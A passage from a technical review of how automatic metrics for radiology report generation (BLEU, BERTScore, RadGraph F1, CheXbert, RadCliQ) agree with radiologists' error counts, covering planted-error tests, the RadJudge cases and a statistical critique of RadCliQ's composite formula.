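A metric can agree fairly well with radiologists' total error counts and still miss one kind of error almost completely if that kind is rare. For example, the 50 ReXVal candidates retrieved with BLEU contain an average of only 0.113 wrong locations each, so a metric that ignores location loses little agreement on them. Researchers have looked for the errors that metrics miss by sorting the ReXVal errors into categories, and by inserting known errors into reports and measuring how far the scores fall.

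### Errors in the top-scoring reports

Since each ReXVal candidate is one metric's top-scoring report, errors that are common among a metric's candidates are errors that it penalizes too little. Yu and colleagues compared the four groups of 50 candidates in each error category, and their preprint gives these average counts per report:

| Error | Reports retrieved with | All errors | Significant errors |
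|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | BLEU | 0.807 | 0.607 |
| False finding | BERTScore | 0.477 | 0.363 |
| False finding | RadGraph F1 | 0.427 | 0.300 |
| Wrong location | CheXbert similarity | 0.227 | 0.193 |
| Wrong location | BLEU | 0.113 | 0.087 |

In the other four categories, the differences between metrics were not statistically significant, but 50 reports per metric may contain too few of those errors to reveal a difference. The method also only compares metrics with each other, because even a perfect metric would retrieve a report with errors if the archive had no error-free match for an unusual reference.

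Yu and colleagues tested the differences with t-tests that treated each radiologist's count for each report as a separate observation, which gives 300 per metric. But these are six readings of the same 50 reports, and readings of the same report tend to agree. If two radiologists' counts correlate at r, six readings carry only as much information as

6 / (1 + 5r)

independent ones. For significant false findings in the reports retrieved with BLEU and BERTScore, Li and colleagues found correlations of about 0.55. Six readings are then worth 1.6 independent ones, and the 300 observations are worth about 80. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 times as large as the t-test assumes.

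As a rough guide to what this does to the results, suppose that the variance of the counts equals their mean, as it does for rare, independent events. The differences in significant errors would then be this many standard errors wide:

| Difference | Size | 300 independent counts | Adjusted for repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings, BLEU minus BERTScore | 0.244 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| False findings, BLEU minus RadGraph F1 | 0.307 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
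| Wrong locations, CheXbert minus BLEU | 0.106 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Yu and colleagues ran 12 such tests per category, so they set a strict significance threshold. For a single result among the 12 to be significant, the difference would have to be at least about 3.1 standard errors. On this estimate, none of the three differences would meet the threshold.

The t-tests also ignored the fact that all four candidates for a study share a reference, which works in the opposite direction. A long or unusual reference leads to more errors in all four. Comparing two candidates for the same study removes that variation and could make the differences clearer again. A better test would average the six counts for each report, subtract one metric's average from the other's for each study, and test the 50 differences.

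For now, the result for false findings is more convincing than the result for locations, because BLEU's reports contained far more false findings than the reports of two other metrics. Across 50 reports, the average radiologist marked only about 11 wrong locations for CheXbert similarity and 6 for BLEU, so a handful of reports could account for the difference.

### Reports with planted errors

By planting errors in reports, researchers can get as many examples of each kind as they need, including rare ones. Li and colleagues took 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from ReXVal and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, such as location, severity, negation, size or writing style. Half of the 400 rewrites contain a clinically significant error, and the rest contain a harmless change. Clinicians checked every pair of original and rewritten reports.

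Li and colleagues averaged each metric's scores separately for rewrites with significant errors ("discrimination", where lower is better) and for harmless rewrites ("robustness", where higher is better). Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and each of the first seven rows averages ten pairs.

| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation error | 83 | 89 | 98 | 69 | 89 |
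| Wrong degree of certainty | 76 | 88 | 98 | 60 | 86 |
| Wrong location | 88 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong severity | 90 | 95 | 99 | 95 | 87 |
| Wrong size or distance | 92 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| Wrong comparison | 86 | 91 | 98 | 97 | 86 |
| Omitted comparison | 68 | 86 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| All 200 significant errors | 78 | 88 | 97 | 88 | 81 |
| All 200 harmless changes | 42 | 66 | 93 | 90 | 59 |

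The metrics use different scales, so the table is more informative read down the columns than across the rows. BERTScore's averages of 97 and 93 are raw scores, which make its discrimination look poor and its robustness look excellent. Rescaled with the earlier invented baseline of 0.80, they would be 87 and 65, almost the same as ROUGE-L's.

Four of the five metrics gave harmless changes lower average scores than significant errors, but the two averages are hard to compare. Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and cut it from many of the harmless ones, so that shared text wouldn't hide the change. Changing one word in the middle of a 30-word report gives a BLEU-2 of 0.95, while the same change in a six-word fragment gives 0.71, whatever the word means. For harmless changes of severity, BLEU's average was exactly 0. A change such as "Severe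 cardiomegaly" to "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" leaves hardly any text to match.

The same problem affects a test of whether scores fall steadily as errors get worse (monotonicity). Li and colleagues rewrote four ReXVal references at five levels: changes of style, minor harmless inaccuracies, one significant error, several significant errors, and an internal contradiction. Every metric's average fell at the second level, rose at the third, fell at the fourth and rose at the fifth. They attribute the rises to the amount of text changed, since a single significant error or contradiction takes only a few words. Four references are too few to show much about severity, and it is debatable whether one contradiction is worse than several significant errors. Still, the results suggest that the scores depended more on how many words changed than on how important those words were.

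Baharoon and colleagues tested metrics on RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in ten categories. In each case, three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how several candidate reports should rank. A metric passes a case if its scores give the same ranking. If the radiologists considered candidates equivalent, the metric's scores for them may differ by no more than 0.01. Each entry below is the number of cases passed out of three.

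| Category | ROUGE-L | BLEU | RadGraph | BERTScore | CheXbert | RadCliQ-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clinical practicality | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
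| Diagnostic precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinical significance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial credit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The LLM-based scorer GREEN passed 10 cases, and Baharoon and colleagues' own metric, CRIMSON, passed all 30. Several categories of cases match CRIMSON's design rules, such as giving no credit for normal findings and taking the patient's age into account, so its perfect result isn't independent evidence for the metric. The cases are also deliberately difficult. Random guessing would pass half of all cases with two candidates and a clear winner, yet no older metric passed more than 8 of 30.

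ROUGE-L came last here, although it had the highest average tau of the older metrics in the same paper's test on ReXVal. The two results are compatible because RadJudge includes cases where shared wording and clinical correctness do not match, and such cases may be uncommon among the ReXVal impressions. A failed case shows that a metric can make a certain mistake, but not how often it does so on ordinary reports.

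### False findings and negation

BLEU's length penalty may explain why its top-scoring reports contain so many false findings. The earlier reference was "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." If one candidate replaces the second sentence with "Large pneumothorax" and another leaves it out, the penalty lowers only the shorter candidate's score.

| Metric | "Large pneumothorax" | Sentence left out |
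|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A radiologist would worry much more about the false pneumothorax, but BLEU-2 scores the candidate containing it higher, because that candidate matches five of six words and is as long as the reference, while the other is too short. A search with BLEU therefore tends to return reports that are long enough, even if the extra words are wrong. RadGraph F1 and CheXbert F1 rank the two candidates correctly, because a false finding adds something unmatched to the candidate, while leaving out a normal statement lowers the score little or not at all.

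Of the 20 kinds of significant error that Li and colleagues tested, CheXbert F1 gave its lowest scores to wrong degrees of certainty (60) and negation errors (69). Harmless changes to certainty and negation averaged 90 and 84. A good metric should score significant errors lower than harmless changes, and the removal of context can't explain the difference here, since short texts generally lower scores. CheXbert's labeller was trained to distinguish positive, negative and uncertain mentions, so changing "may represent pneumonia" to "pneumonia" can change a label, while changing "may be" to "appears to be" probably doesn't.

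This advantage applies only to findings covered by the 14 labels. A falsely reported hernia, for example, has no label of its own. CheXbert also failed all three RadJudge cases on false findings, though three cases are too few to show a general weakness.

Word-based metrics treat "no" like any other word. RadGraph F1 records whether a finding is present or absent, but a reversed finding changes only one or a few items in the graph, and in a long report the rest still match. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as confusing relatedness with compatibility. "Effusion" and "no effusion" concern the same topic and share most of their words, but they can't both be true of the same patient. The paper's LLM-based scorer has an explicit rule against matching contradictory statements. It scored a correct rewording higher than a rewrite with the opposite meaning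 in 597 of 599 cases.

BERTScore is especially insensitive to reversals of side or negation. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert errors, mainly of these two kinds, into chest CT reports and compared the results with the originals. With multiple errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09 with one error, 0.16 with two and 0.40 with multiple errors. Nobody independently checked whether the language model had made the intended changes, and the metrics' scales differ, but ordinary differences in wording can easily hide a drop of 0.02.

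### Omissions

BLEU has no recall, yet it penalized planted omissions more than any other type of error. Li and colleagues separated omissions, added findings and inaccuracies for four aspects: location, severity, description and comparison. Averaging their results over these aspects gives:

| Metric | Omission | Added finding | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75 | 84 | 87 |
| ROUGE-L | 90 | 92 | 92 |
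| BERTScore | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| CheXbert F1 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| RadGraph F1 | 83 | 86 | 85 |

Differences in length alone could produce the BLEU and ROUGE-L results. If a rewrite drops a fifth of the words and changes nothing else, BLEU is about 0.78 and ROUGE-L is 0.89. If it adds a fifth, they are about 0.83 and 0.91. All four values are close to the averages in the table. The scores would be the same whether the missing words described a tumour or the patient's position.

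BLEU's apparent strength at detecting omissions may not carry over to model-written reports. A model that misses a nodule will often write something else in its place, such as "The lungs are clear", and so avoid the brevity penalty.

Normal findings make omissions harder to detect. Suppose the reference is "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. No focal consolidation. Normal heart size." One candidate contains the three normal statements but omits the effusion, the only abnormality. Another contains only the effusion. The first gets a BLEU-2 of 0.61 and a ROUGE-L of 0.80, while the second gets 0.14 and 0.50. RadGraph F1 has the same weakness because it also counts absent findings and normal anatomy as entities. CheXbert F1 gives 0 to the first candidate and 1 to the second because it counts only conditions marked as present. This probably helped CheXbert pass two of the three RadJudge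 cases on normal findings, where the other metrics in the table passed none.

Whether an omission matters can also depend on the patient. Baharoon and colleagues give the example of calcium in the wall of the aorta, which is expected at age 75 but may need follow-up at 25. All the older metrics compare only the two texts, so they give the same score at either age. Better word matching or entity extraction wouldn't help them pass the test cases on patient context, because that context isn't in their input.

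### Side and location

Wrong locations are among the errors that lower scores least. CheXbert F1 averaged 99.9 out of 100 on the ten rewrites with a wrong location, as we would expect, because its labels don't record where a finding is. The lack of locations in the labels could also explain why CheXbert similarity retrieved more reports with wrong locations than BLEU did, and it makes that result more believable than the statistics alone do.

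BERTScore averaged 99.5 on these rewrites, its highest result for any kind of significant error, probably because its vectors for "left" and "right" are so similar. RadGraph F1 is the only one of the five that records anatomy as a separate type of information, but it still averaged 90. Under Baharoon and colleagues' rules, a wrong lung is a significant error, while "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. RadGraph F1 treats all anatomical words alike, so either change can lose it one matching entity and the relations attached to that entity. To follow the rules, a metric would have to account for which places are near each other and when the difference affects treatment.

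Location errors show one of the clearest differences between the older metrics and GREEN, an LLM-based scorer. None of the older metrics, including RadCliQ-v1, passed any of the three RadJudge cases on location, while GREEN passed all three. GREEN averaged 67 on the rewrites with a wrong location, compared with 74 for significant errors in general.

Incomplete references cause metrics to penalize correct findings. If the reference mentions an effusion without its side and the candidate correctly places it on the right, the word "right" has no match and lowers BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1. RadJudge includes cases in which the reference leaves out a location, because real reports often do.

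### Severity and size

A wrong severity or measurement usually changes a single word or number. On reports rewritten to contain such errors, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore averaged at least 90, and RadGraph F1 averaged 87 for severity and 92 for size. CheXbert F1 scored 95 for severity and 94 for size, because CheXbert gives a small effusion and a large one the same label.

Exact matching ignores how far apart two severity words are. If the reference has "small", then "tiny", "moderate" and "large" all count as equally wrong, whereas Baharoon and colleagues' rules treat "tiny" as a negligible difference and "large" as a significant one. BERTScore could in principle make this distinction, because its vectors can place "tiny" closer to "small" than "large" is. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors too, and BERTScore's average of 99.2 for wrong severities leaves little room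 to separate negligible errors from significant ones.

BLEU and ROUGE-L also can't distinguish significant numerical errors from harmless ones. In Li and colleagues' examples, changing the reported size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm is significant, while changing the reported position of a breathing tube's tip from 1 cm to 0.9 cm above the point where the airway divides is harmless. Both metrics count one changed number in each case. Telling the two errors apart requires calculating the size of the change and comparing it with a medical threshold. CRIMSON's rules, for instance, ignore differences of up to 2 mm for lung nodules under 6 mm and up to 4 mm for larger nodules.

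BERTScore and RadCliQ-v1 each passed two of the three RadJudge cases on measurement, and ROUGE-L, BLEU and RadGraph each passed one. With two candidates, a metric can pass by luck if the one with the worse measurement also has less similar wording, so these passes don't show that any of the metrics can compare sizes.

### Comparison with earlier images

One planted error changes "Pulmonary edema has improved" to "Pulmonary edema has worsened", which could lead a doctor to increase medication that is already working. CheXbert F1 averaged 97 on wrong comparisons because edema is present in both versions and the labels don't record change over time. BERTScore averaged 98, probably because "improved" and "worsened" appear in the same contexts, like "left" and "right".

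BLEU and RadGraph F1 both fell to 86, but harmless changes to comparisons lowered them much further, BLEU to 30 and RadGraph F1 to 57. The context that was cut explains some of this, and the rest comes from the many ways radiologists can describe the same trend. "Less severe" and "slightly improved" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while the opposites "has improved" and "has worsened" share the word "has".

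ReXVal provides little evidence on how well metrics catch errors in comparisons with earlier images, because even the six radiologists' counts of these errors correlated only weakly with one another. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by removing such comparisons before they score a report. This prevents their scorer from penalizing a model for inventing an earlier scan, but also from detecting that a model has called a worsening disease improved, or the opposite.

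### Harmless rewording

A metric that lowers the score for every change of wording penalizes correct reports along with wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' test, reports with harmless changes of style, such as a different sentence order, averaged 30 on BLEU, 36 on ROUGE-L and 44 on RadGraph F1, but 89 on BERTScore and 80 on CheXbert F1. The cut context exaggerates the low figures, but we would expect low scores from metrics that need exact word matches.

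Two studies of other kinds of scan found similar effects. In one, Sharma and colleagues had a language model rephrase chest CT reports written by seven models, in a way meant to preserve the medical content. Scores on the general language metrics, which included BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, fell by between 1% and 49%. RadGraph F1 fell by 42% for one model and rose by 69% for another. Changes that large could reorder a leaderboard even if each model's clinical accuracy stayed the same.

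*Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested how deliberate changes to spine MRI reports affected metric scores. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2% and BERTScore by 6.6%, and superficial structural changes lowered them by 12.6% and 11.5%. Reversing negations lowered scores by only 6.6%, and swapping locations lowered them by 5.3%. In this test, rearranging a correct report could lower the score more than putting a finding in the wrong place.

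BERTScore passed none of RadJudge's three paraphrase cases despite its high average for harmless changes, probably because of the pass rule. When radiologists consider two candidates equivalent, a metric must score them within 0.01 of each other to pass, and even a mild paraphrase can change BERTScore by more than that. CheXbert passed two of the three cases, probably because a paraphrase often leaves all the labels unchanged, so the scores tie.

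## Does combining the metrics, as RadCliQ does, agree better with radiologists?

Combining metrics probably improves agreement with the ReXVal error counts a little, but the evidence is thin. On 40 ReXVal reports not used to fit it, RadCliQ, a weighted sum of other metrics, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.615, compared with 0.537 for the best single metric. In a 2026 test on all 200 reports, however, RadCliQ's tau was 0.12 to 0.35, lower than most of the metrics it combines. A weighted sum could hardly do so much worse than its parts, so the cause may be how the score was converted afterwards.

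### Why a sum can beat its parts

Each metric makes some mistakes that the others don't. BLEU penalizes false findings too little, for example, while CheXbert F1 ignores the side of an effusion. If the mistakes are unrelated, they partly cancel in a sum, just as the radiologists' personal deviations do in an average. Suppose k metrics each agree with the radiologists at a Pearson correlation of r, and correlate with one another at ρ. If we put them on a common scale and add them up, the sum agrees with the radiologists at

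r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)]

For metrics with an r of 0.60, this gives:

| Correlation between the metrics | Sum of two | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Combining metrics greatly improves agreement with radiologists only if the metrics differ a lot. BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 all give higher scores for shared wording, so their scores probably often rise and fall together.

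ReXVal may also exaggerate the gain from combining metrics, because the metric used to retrieve a candidate report tends to score it too high. The other three metrics are less affected, so adding them corrects the inflated score. Model output isn't chosen for its high score on one metric, so this part of the gain would disappear there.

### The original formula

Yu and colleagues fitted RadCliQ, short for Radiology Report Clinical Quality, to the radiologists' error counts. The version in the 2022 preprint uses linear regression, which chooses the weights that bring a weighted sum as close as possible to known values. Its inputs are BLEU-2 and RadGraph F1, each standardized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

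predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × z(BLEU) − 0.526 × z(RadGraph)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a report's score is above the mean. The weights are negative because reports with higher scores tend to have fewer errors, so a lower RadCliQ is better. The intercept, 1.642, is the average number of errors per candidate report across the 200 candidates.

| BLEU | RadGraph F1 | Predicted errors |
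|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1.64 |
| 1 standard deviation better | 1 better | 0.56 |
| 1 worse | 1 worse | 2.73 |
| 1 better | 1 worse | 1.61 |
| 2 better | 2 better | −0.53 |

In the fourth row, a high BLEU score for wording almost exactly offsets a low RadGraph F1 score for medical content, because the regression gives BLEU slightly more weight. A radiologist wouldn't let good wording make up for poor medical content.

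The predicted number of errors in the last row is below zero, which is impossible. Linear regression has no lower limit, and the prediction falls below zero once both scores are more than about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Suppose both metrics have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.30 (invented but plausible values). An exact copy of the reference scores 1 on both, so its predicted count is −0.35. A candidate that shares nothing with the reference scores 0 on both, so its predicted count is 3.27 however many errors it contains. RadCliQ is therefore better suited to ranking reports than to estimating their number of errors.

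A sum also can't correct a mistake that all its inputs share. In the earlier example, candidate A put an effusion on the wrong side and candidate B correctly reworded the reference. A scored 0.71 on BLEU-2 and 0.73 on RadGraph F1, and B scored 0.27 and 0.30. With the same invented means and standard deviations, the formula predicts 0.7 errors for A and 2.2 for B. Any negative weights would give the same order, because A scores higher on both inputs.

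The formula explains 42.3% of the variance in ReXVal's error counts, a Pearson correlation of 0.65. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect metric could explain only about 83%, because the rest is noise from the radiologists. The formula therefore explains about half of the variance that a metric could explain.

RadCliQ's tau was 0.522, compared with about 0.46 for each of its two inputs and 0.500 for BERTScore, which it doesn't include. It therefore ordered only about 1% more of the pairs correctly than BERTScore did. The preprint fitted and tested the formula on the same 200 reports, which inflates the measured agreement, but probably only slightly because the formula has just two weights.

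### Why BERTScore was left out at first

The researchers left BERTScore out of the formula, despite its high tau, because of a separate check on whole models. They compared the scores of five report-writing models with those of a baseline that picks a random report from the archive. All five models scored above the baseline on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all of them did on BERTScore or CheXbert similarity.

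One possible reason, according to the preprint, is that metrics behave differently on reports of lower quality than the ReXVal candidates. Another is that models can phrase the same content in many ways. The inputs were chosen based on system-level behaviour, while the weights came from single reports.

### Two versions under one name

Later descriptions of RadCliQ list four inputs instead of two. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review of factual errors in medical language models, describes RadCliQ as a weighted sum of BLEU and RadGraph F1. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a later review, also lists BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, as do Xu and colleagues. The later version brought back these two metrics, which had failed the check against random reports.

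The change probably came with RadCliQ-v1. The calculation switched to v1 on 15 May 2023, about three months before the journal paper appeared, according to the release notes of rajpurkarlab's *CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), the official code for the study. The program that scores submissions to the ReXrank leaderboard, documented in *ReXrank metric*, uses the same code to calculate separate v0 and v1 scores.

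RadCliQ v0 may not be the preprint's two-input formula. The general description in rajpurkarlab's *CXR-Report-Metric* lists BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1 alongside RadCliQ without linking them to a version. The number of inputs also doesn't show how much each one matters, because a regression can give an input a weight close to zero. The worked values above therefore apply only to the preprint's formula, and readers of a paper that reports "RadCliQ" without a version number can't be sure what was calculated.

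### Forty reports held back

For the 2023 journal paper, the researchers fitted RadCliQ on part of ReXVal and tested it on 40 other reports. This is a fairer test than the preprint's because RadCliQ was not fitted to the error counts it had to predict. Huang and colleagues later tested FineRadScore, their LLM-based scorer, on the same 40 reports.

| Metric | Tau on the 40 reports | Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties |
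|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.414 | 71% |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 75% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.528 | 76% |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.537 | 77% |
| RadCliQ | 0.615 | 81% |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 0.70 | 85% |

Forty reports form 780 pairs. RadCliQ orders about 30 more of these pairs correctly than CheXbert similarity does, and FineRadScore orders about 33 more correctly than RadCliQ does. Both gaps are within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals for CheXbert similarity and FineRadScore include RadCliQ's value of 0.615.

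The 40 test reports are also less independent of the fitting data than they look. If the split kept each study's four candidates together, the test covers only ten references. If it didn't, the regression was fitted to other candidates for some of the same references. Either way, the test reports come from the same archive and selection process as the reports used for fitting.

Health Imaging's *New scoring systems help grade the accuracy of AI-generated radiology reports* quotes the journal paper's claim that RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ "demonstrate stronger correlation with radiologists' evaluations" than earlier metrics. The 40-report figures are less conclusive. They point in that direction for RadCliQ but not for RadGraph F1, which did slightly worse than CheXbert similarity, an existing metric.

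### A much lower result in 2026

Baharoon and colleagues included RadCliQ-v1 in their comparison on the four groups of 50 ReXVal candidates. The last column of the table gives the weakest Pearson correlation among the four metrics that RadCliQ combines.

| Candidates retrieved with | RadCliQ-v1, tau | RadCliQ-v1, Pearson's r | Weakest single metric, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.34 (0.21 to 0.46) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.52) | 0.45 (CheXbert) |
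| BERTScore | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.48) | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.53) | 0.34 (CheXbert) |
| RadGraph | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.06 (0.11 to 0.28) | 0.23 (BLEU) |
| BLEU | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.53) | 0.23 (CheXbert) |

RadCliQ-v1's average tau over the four groups is 0.27, lower than that of any metric it combines. The weakest of those, CheXbert, averages 0.31. RadCliQ-v1 was fitted on data from these same reports, which should have given it an advantage.

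Neither the type of error counted nor the grouping of candidates explains the drop. RadCliQ predicts all errors, while this test counts only significant ones, but in the preprint, restricting the count this way lowered the tau of single metrics by at most 0.039. Dividing the candidates into groups affects every metric, yet RadGraph and BERTScore still did well.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the result. Put all the inputs on a scale where higher means better, so that every weight w is positive. If input i agrees with the radiologists at a Pearson correlation of rᵢ, the sum agrees at

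r of the sum = Σ wᵢrᵢ / (standard deviation of the sum)

With standardized inputs, the standard deviation of the weighted sum can't be larger than the total of the weights. The sum's correlation is therefore at least the weighted average of the inputs' correlations, as long as that average is positive, and so at least as high as the weakest input's. This holds for any weights, including those fitted on a different dataset.

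RadCliQ-v1 breaks this limit in three of the four groups. On the candidates retrieved with RadGraph, for example, its r is 0.06, while the weakest of the four metrics reaches 0.23. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the metrics in the table may not be exactly the ones inside RadCliQ. Xu and colleagues list a separate "RadCliQ variant" of RadGraph F1 in their toolkit, and "CheXbert" in the table may mean CheXbert F1 instead of CheXbert similarity. But different versions would have to be far worse than the ones in the table to bring the weighted sum's r down to 0.06. An error in the calculation, or a conversion applied afterwards, is more likely.

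### Dividing by a number that can be negative

Because a lower RadCliQ is better, some leaderboards publish 1/RadCliQ, so that higher is better in every column. This works as long as all the values are positive. When some are negative, it puts the best reports below the worst, as four invented reports show:

| Report | Errors | RadCliQ | −RadCliQ | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −2.5 |
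| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 3 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

RadCliQ orders the four reports perfectly, so its tau is 1 once the sign is reversed. The reciprocal keeps B, C and D in the right order but puts A, the only report without errors, last. That gets three of the six pairs wrong, so tau falls to 0.

If RadCliQ orders a large set of reports perfectly and a share q of its values is below zero, taking the reciprocal changes tau from 1 to (1 − 2q)². Tau is 0.64 when 10% of the values are below zero, 0.36 when 20% are, and 0.16 when 30% are. An imperfect metric starts with a lower tau but would probably lose a larger share of it, because the reversed pairs compare good reports with bad ones, and the metric is most likely to have ordered those pairs correctly.

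Several details suggest that this happened in the 2026 test, which used the RadEval toolkit. Xu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of report-writing models lists RadCliQ-v1 values of 71.1 to 84.6 for findings written for MIMIC-CXR. These can't be error counts, but they would fit 100/RadCliQ if the original averages were about 1.2 to 1.4. The model with the highest value also has the highest ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so higher evidently means better in that table.

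RadCliQ-v1 probably gives negative values to exact copies of a reference. Xu and colleagues report that the value rises by about 1.7 when an exact copy of "No pleural effusion." is changed to "Pleural effusion." The reversed sentence still has a BERTScore of 0.893 and a RadGraph F1 of 0.50, about twice the best model's average in the benchmark, so its RadCliQ should be lower than the models' 1.2 to 1.4. The exact copy's value would be another 1.7 lower, which puts it under −0.3. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two versions of the toolkit and because the reversal may sharply lower CheXbert similarity. ReXVal probably contains a number of exact copies, and those would be the reports that the reciprocal misplaces.

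The Pearson correlations fit the same explanation. Reciprocals become extreme near zero, so a RadCliQ of 0.01 becomes 100 and −0.01 becomes −100. A few such values can dominate Pearson's r, but not tau, which depends only on order. In the 2026 comparison, r for RadCliQ-v1 is never higher than tau and is clearly lower in two groups, whereas r is higher than tau for nearly every other metric.

One of those Pearson values, 0.06, lies outside its own interval of 0.11 to 0.28. The lower end has probably lost a minus sign, as with the two intervals for BLEU and CheXbert noted earlier. The table may instead give all correlations without their signs, so that an interval from −0.28 to 0.11 around −0.06 would appear as 0.11 to 0.28. In that case, the table doesn't show whether RadCliQ-v1's weak correlation with the radiologists' judgments was positive or negative. A complete reversal is unlikely, since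 RadCliQ-v1 passed all three RadJudge cases on false findings in the same paper.

It is still a hypothesis that the 2026 correlations used the reciprocal of RadCliQ. In one published copy of the toolkit, the main program passes on RadCliQ values unchanged, so any division would have to happen in the component that calculates them or in the scripts that produced the tables. Recalculating the correlations from the raw RadCliQ values would settle whether the reciprocal was used. Until then, the low figures are weak evidence against combining metrics.

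Xu and colleagues' current documentation treats RadCliQ as a distance, for which lower is better, and recommends multiplying it by −1 when higher scores need to mean better reports, which keeps every pair in the right order. This matters most when RadCliQ is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. With the reciprocal, a model would receive a reward of 10 for a report with a RadCliQ of 0.1 but −2.5 for a better one at −0.4, so training would steer it away from its best reports.

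Leaderboards are safer if they average RadCliQ over all reports before taking the reciprocal, because current models' averages still seem to be positive. If a model improved enough to bring its average below zero, its reciprocal would turn negative and it would drop from first place to last. The reciprocal also distorts the distances between models. An improvement in the average from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the reciprocal by 0.17, while an equal improvement from 0.6 to 0.4 raises it by 0.83.

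### What a fitted score gains and loses

RadCliQ is faster than GREEN, an LLM-based scorer. Xu and colleagues measured about 161 milliseconds per report for RadCliQ, about 2,200 for GREEN and 0.09 for BLEU, so scoring one model on ReXrank's 10,000 test studies takes 27 minutes with RadCliQ and about six hours with GREEN. Reinforcement learning may require scoring millions of reports, and at that scale the difference in speed can determine which metric is practical.

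Combining the metrics makes the result hard to interpret. In the preprint's formula, a prediction of 1.6 errors can come from average scores on both inputs, or from high word overlap with poor medical content. Xu and colleagues mention this problem, and Baharoon and colleagues object that RadCliQ doesn't show which findings are wrong. A developer can recover some of the information by publishing the component scores next to the total, but none of the components lists errors either.

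A composite also depends on more settings than a single metric does. Xu and colleagues name RadCliQ among the scores that are difficult to replicate. Each input metric has to be the same version, with the same underlying model, that the researchers used for fitting. The inputs also have to be standardized with the original means and standard deviations. If a developer used the means and standard deviations from a new model's reports, the preprint's formula would predict an average of 1.64 errors regardless of the model's quality.

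The weights are the hardest part of RadCliQ to apply to other reports, because they reflect which inputs were useful on 200 unusually close matches. When the preprint appeared, model output was far outside that range. The best report-writing model reached a BLEU of only 0.087, while the archive's best matches averaged 0.57. RadCliQ predicted 5.5% fewer errors for that model than for reports drawn at random. The model may really have been almost as poor as random selection, or the formula may separate reports badly at the low end of its scale. It's unclear from the preprint which is true, because no radiologist counted the errors in the model's reports.

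## Do the results hold for other reports and other hospitals?

The results mostly do not hold for other reports and hospitals. On RadPref, a set of chest X-ray reports from 2026, the older metrics still agree moderately with radiologists, with taus of 0.30 to 0.43 for significant errors. On most other datasets they hardly agree, and BLEU sometimes gives higher scores to reports with more errors. The raters compared a candidate report with a reference, as in ReXVal, so the difference must come from the reports, the counting method or the raters.

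### Models against random reports

The 2022 preprint that reported the ReXVal results also contained the first sign that they might not hold for other reports. Yu and colleagues used the metrics to score reports from five models and, as a baseline, reports drawn at random from the archive. A model that uses the X-ray should do better than a random draw. BLEU and RadGraph F1 put all five models above the baseline, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, even though BERTScore had the highest tau on the ReXVal reports.

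The preprint offered two possible explanations, that metrics may behave differently on poor reports and that models can word the same content in many ways. Consistent with the first explanation, the best model, M2 Trans, averaged only 0.110 on RadGraph F1, compared with 0.677 for the best matches in the archive. The X-ray may also show things that the reference doesn't describe. A random archive report has an advantage in wording over a model's report because radiologists at the same hospital wrote both the archive report and the reference.

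If low quality is the problem, a metric should do better on good reports, whatever their style. If wording is the problem, it should still fail on good reports that are phrased differently. Later datasets include both kinds of report.

The random-report check is a weak test. BLEU and RadGraph F1 passed by scoring five models above random reports, but no radiologist had confirmed that all five models' reports were better than random ones. In the 2021 pilot study, radiologists ranked the report of the most similar X-ray barely above a random one.

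### RadEvalX: reports from one model

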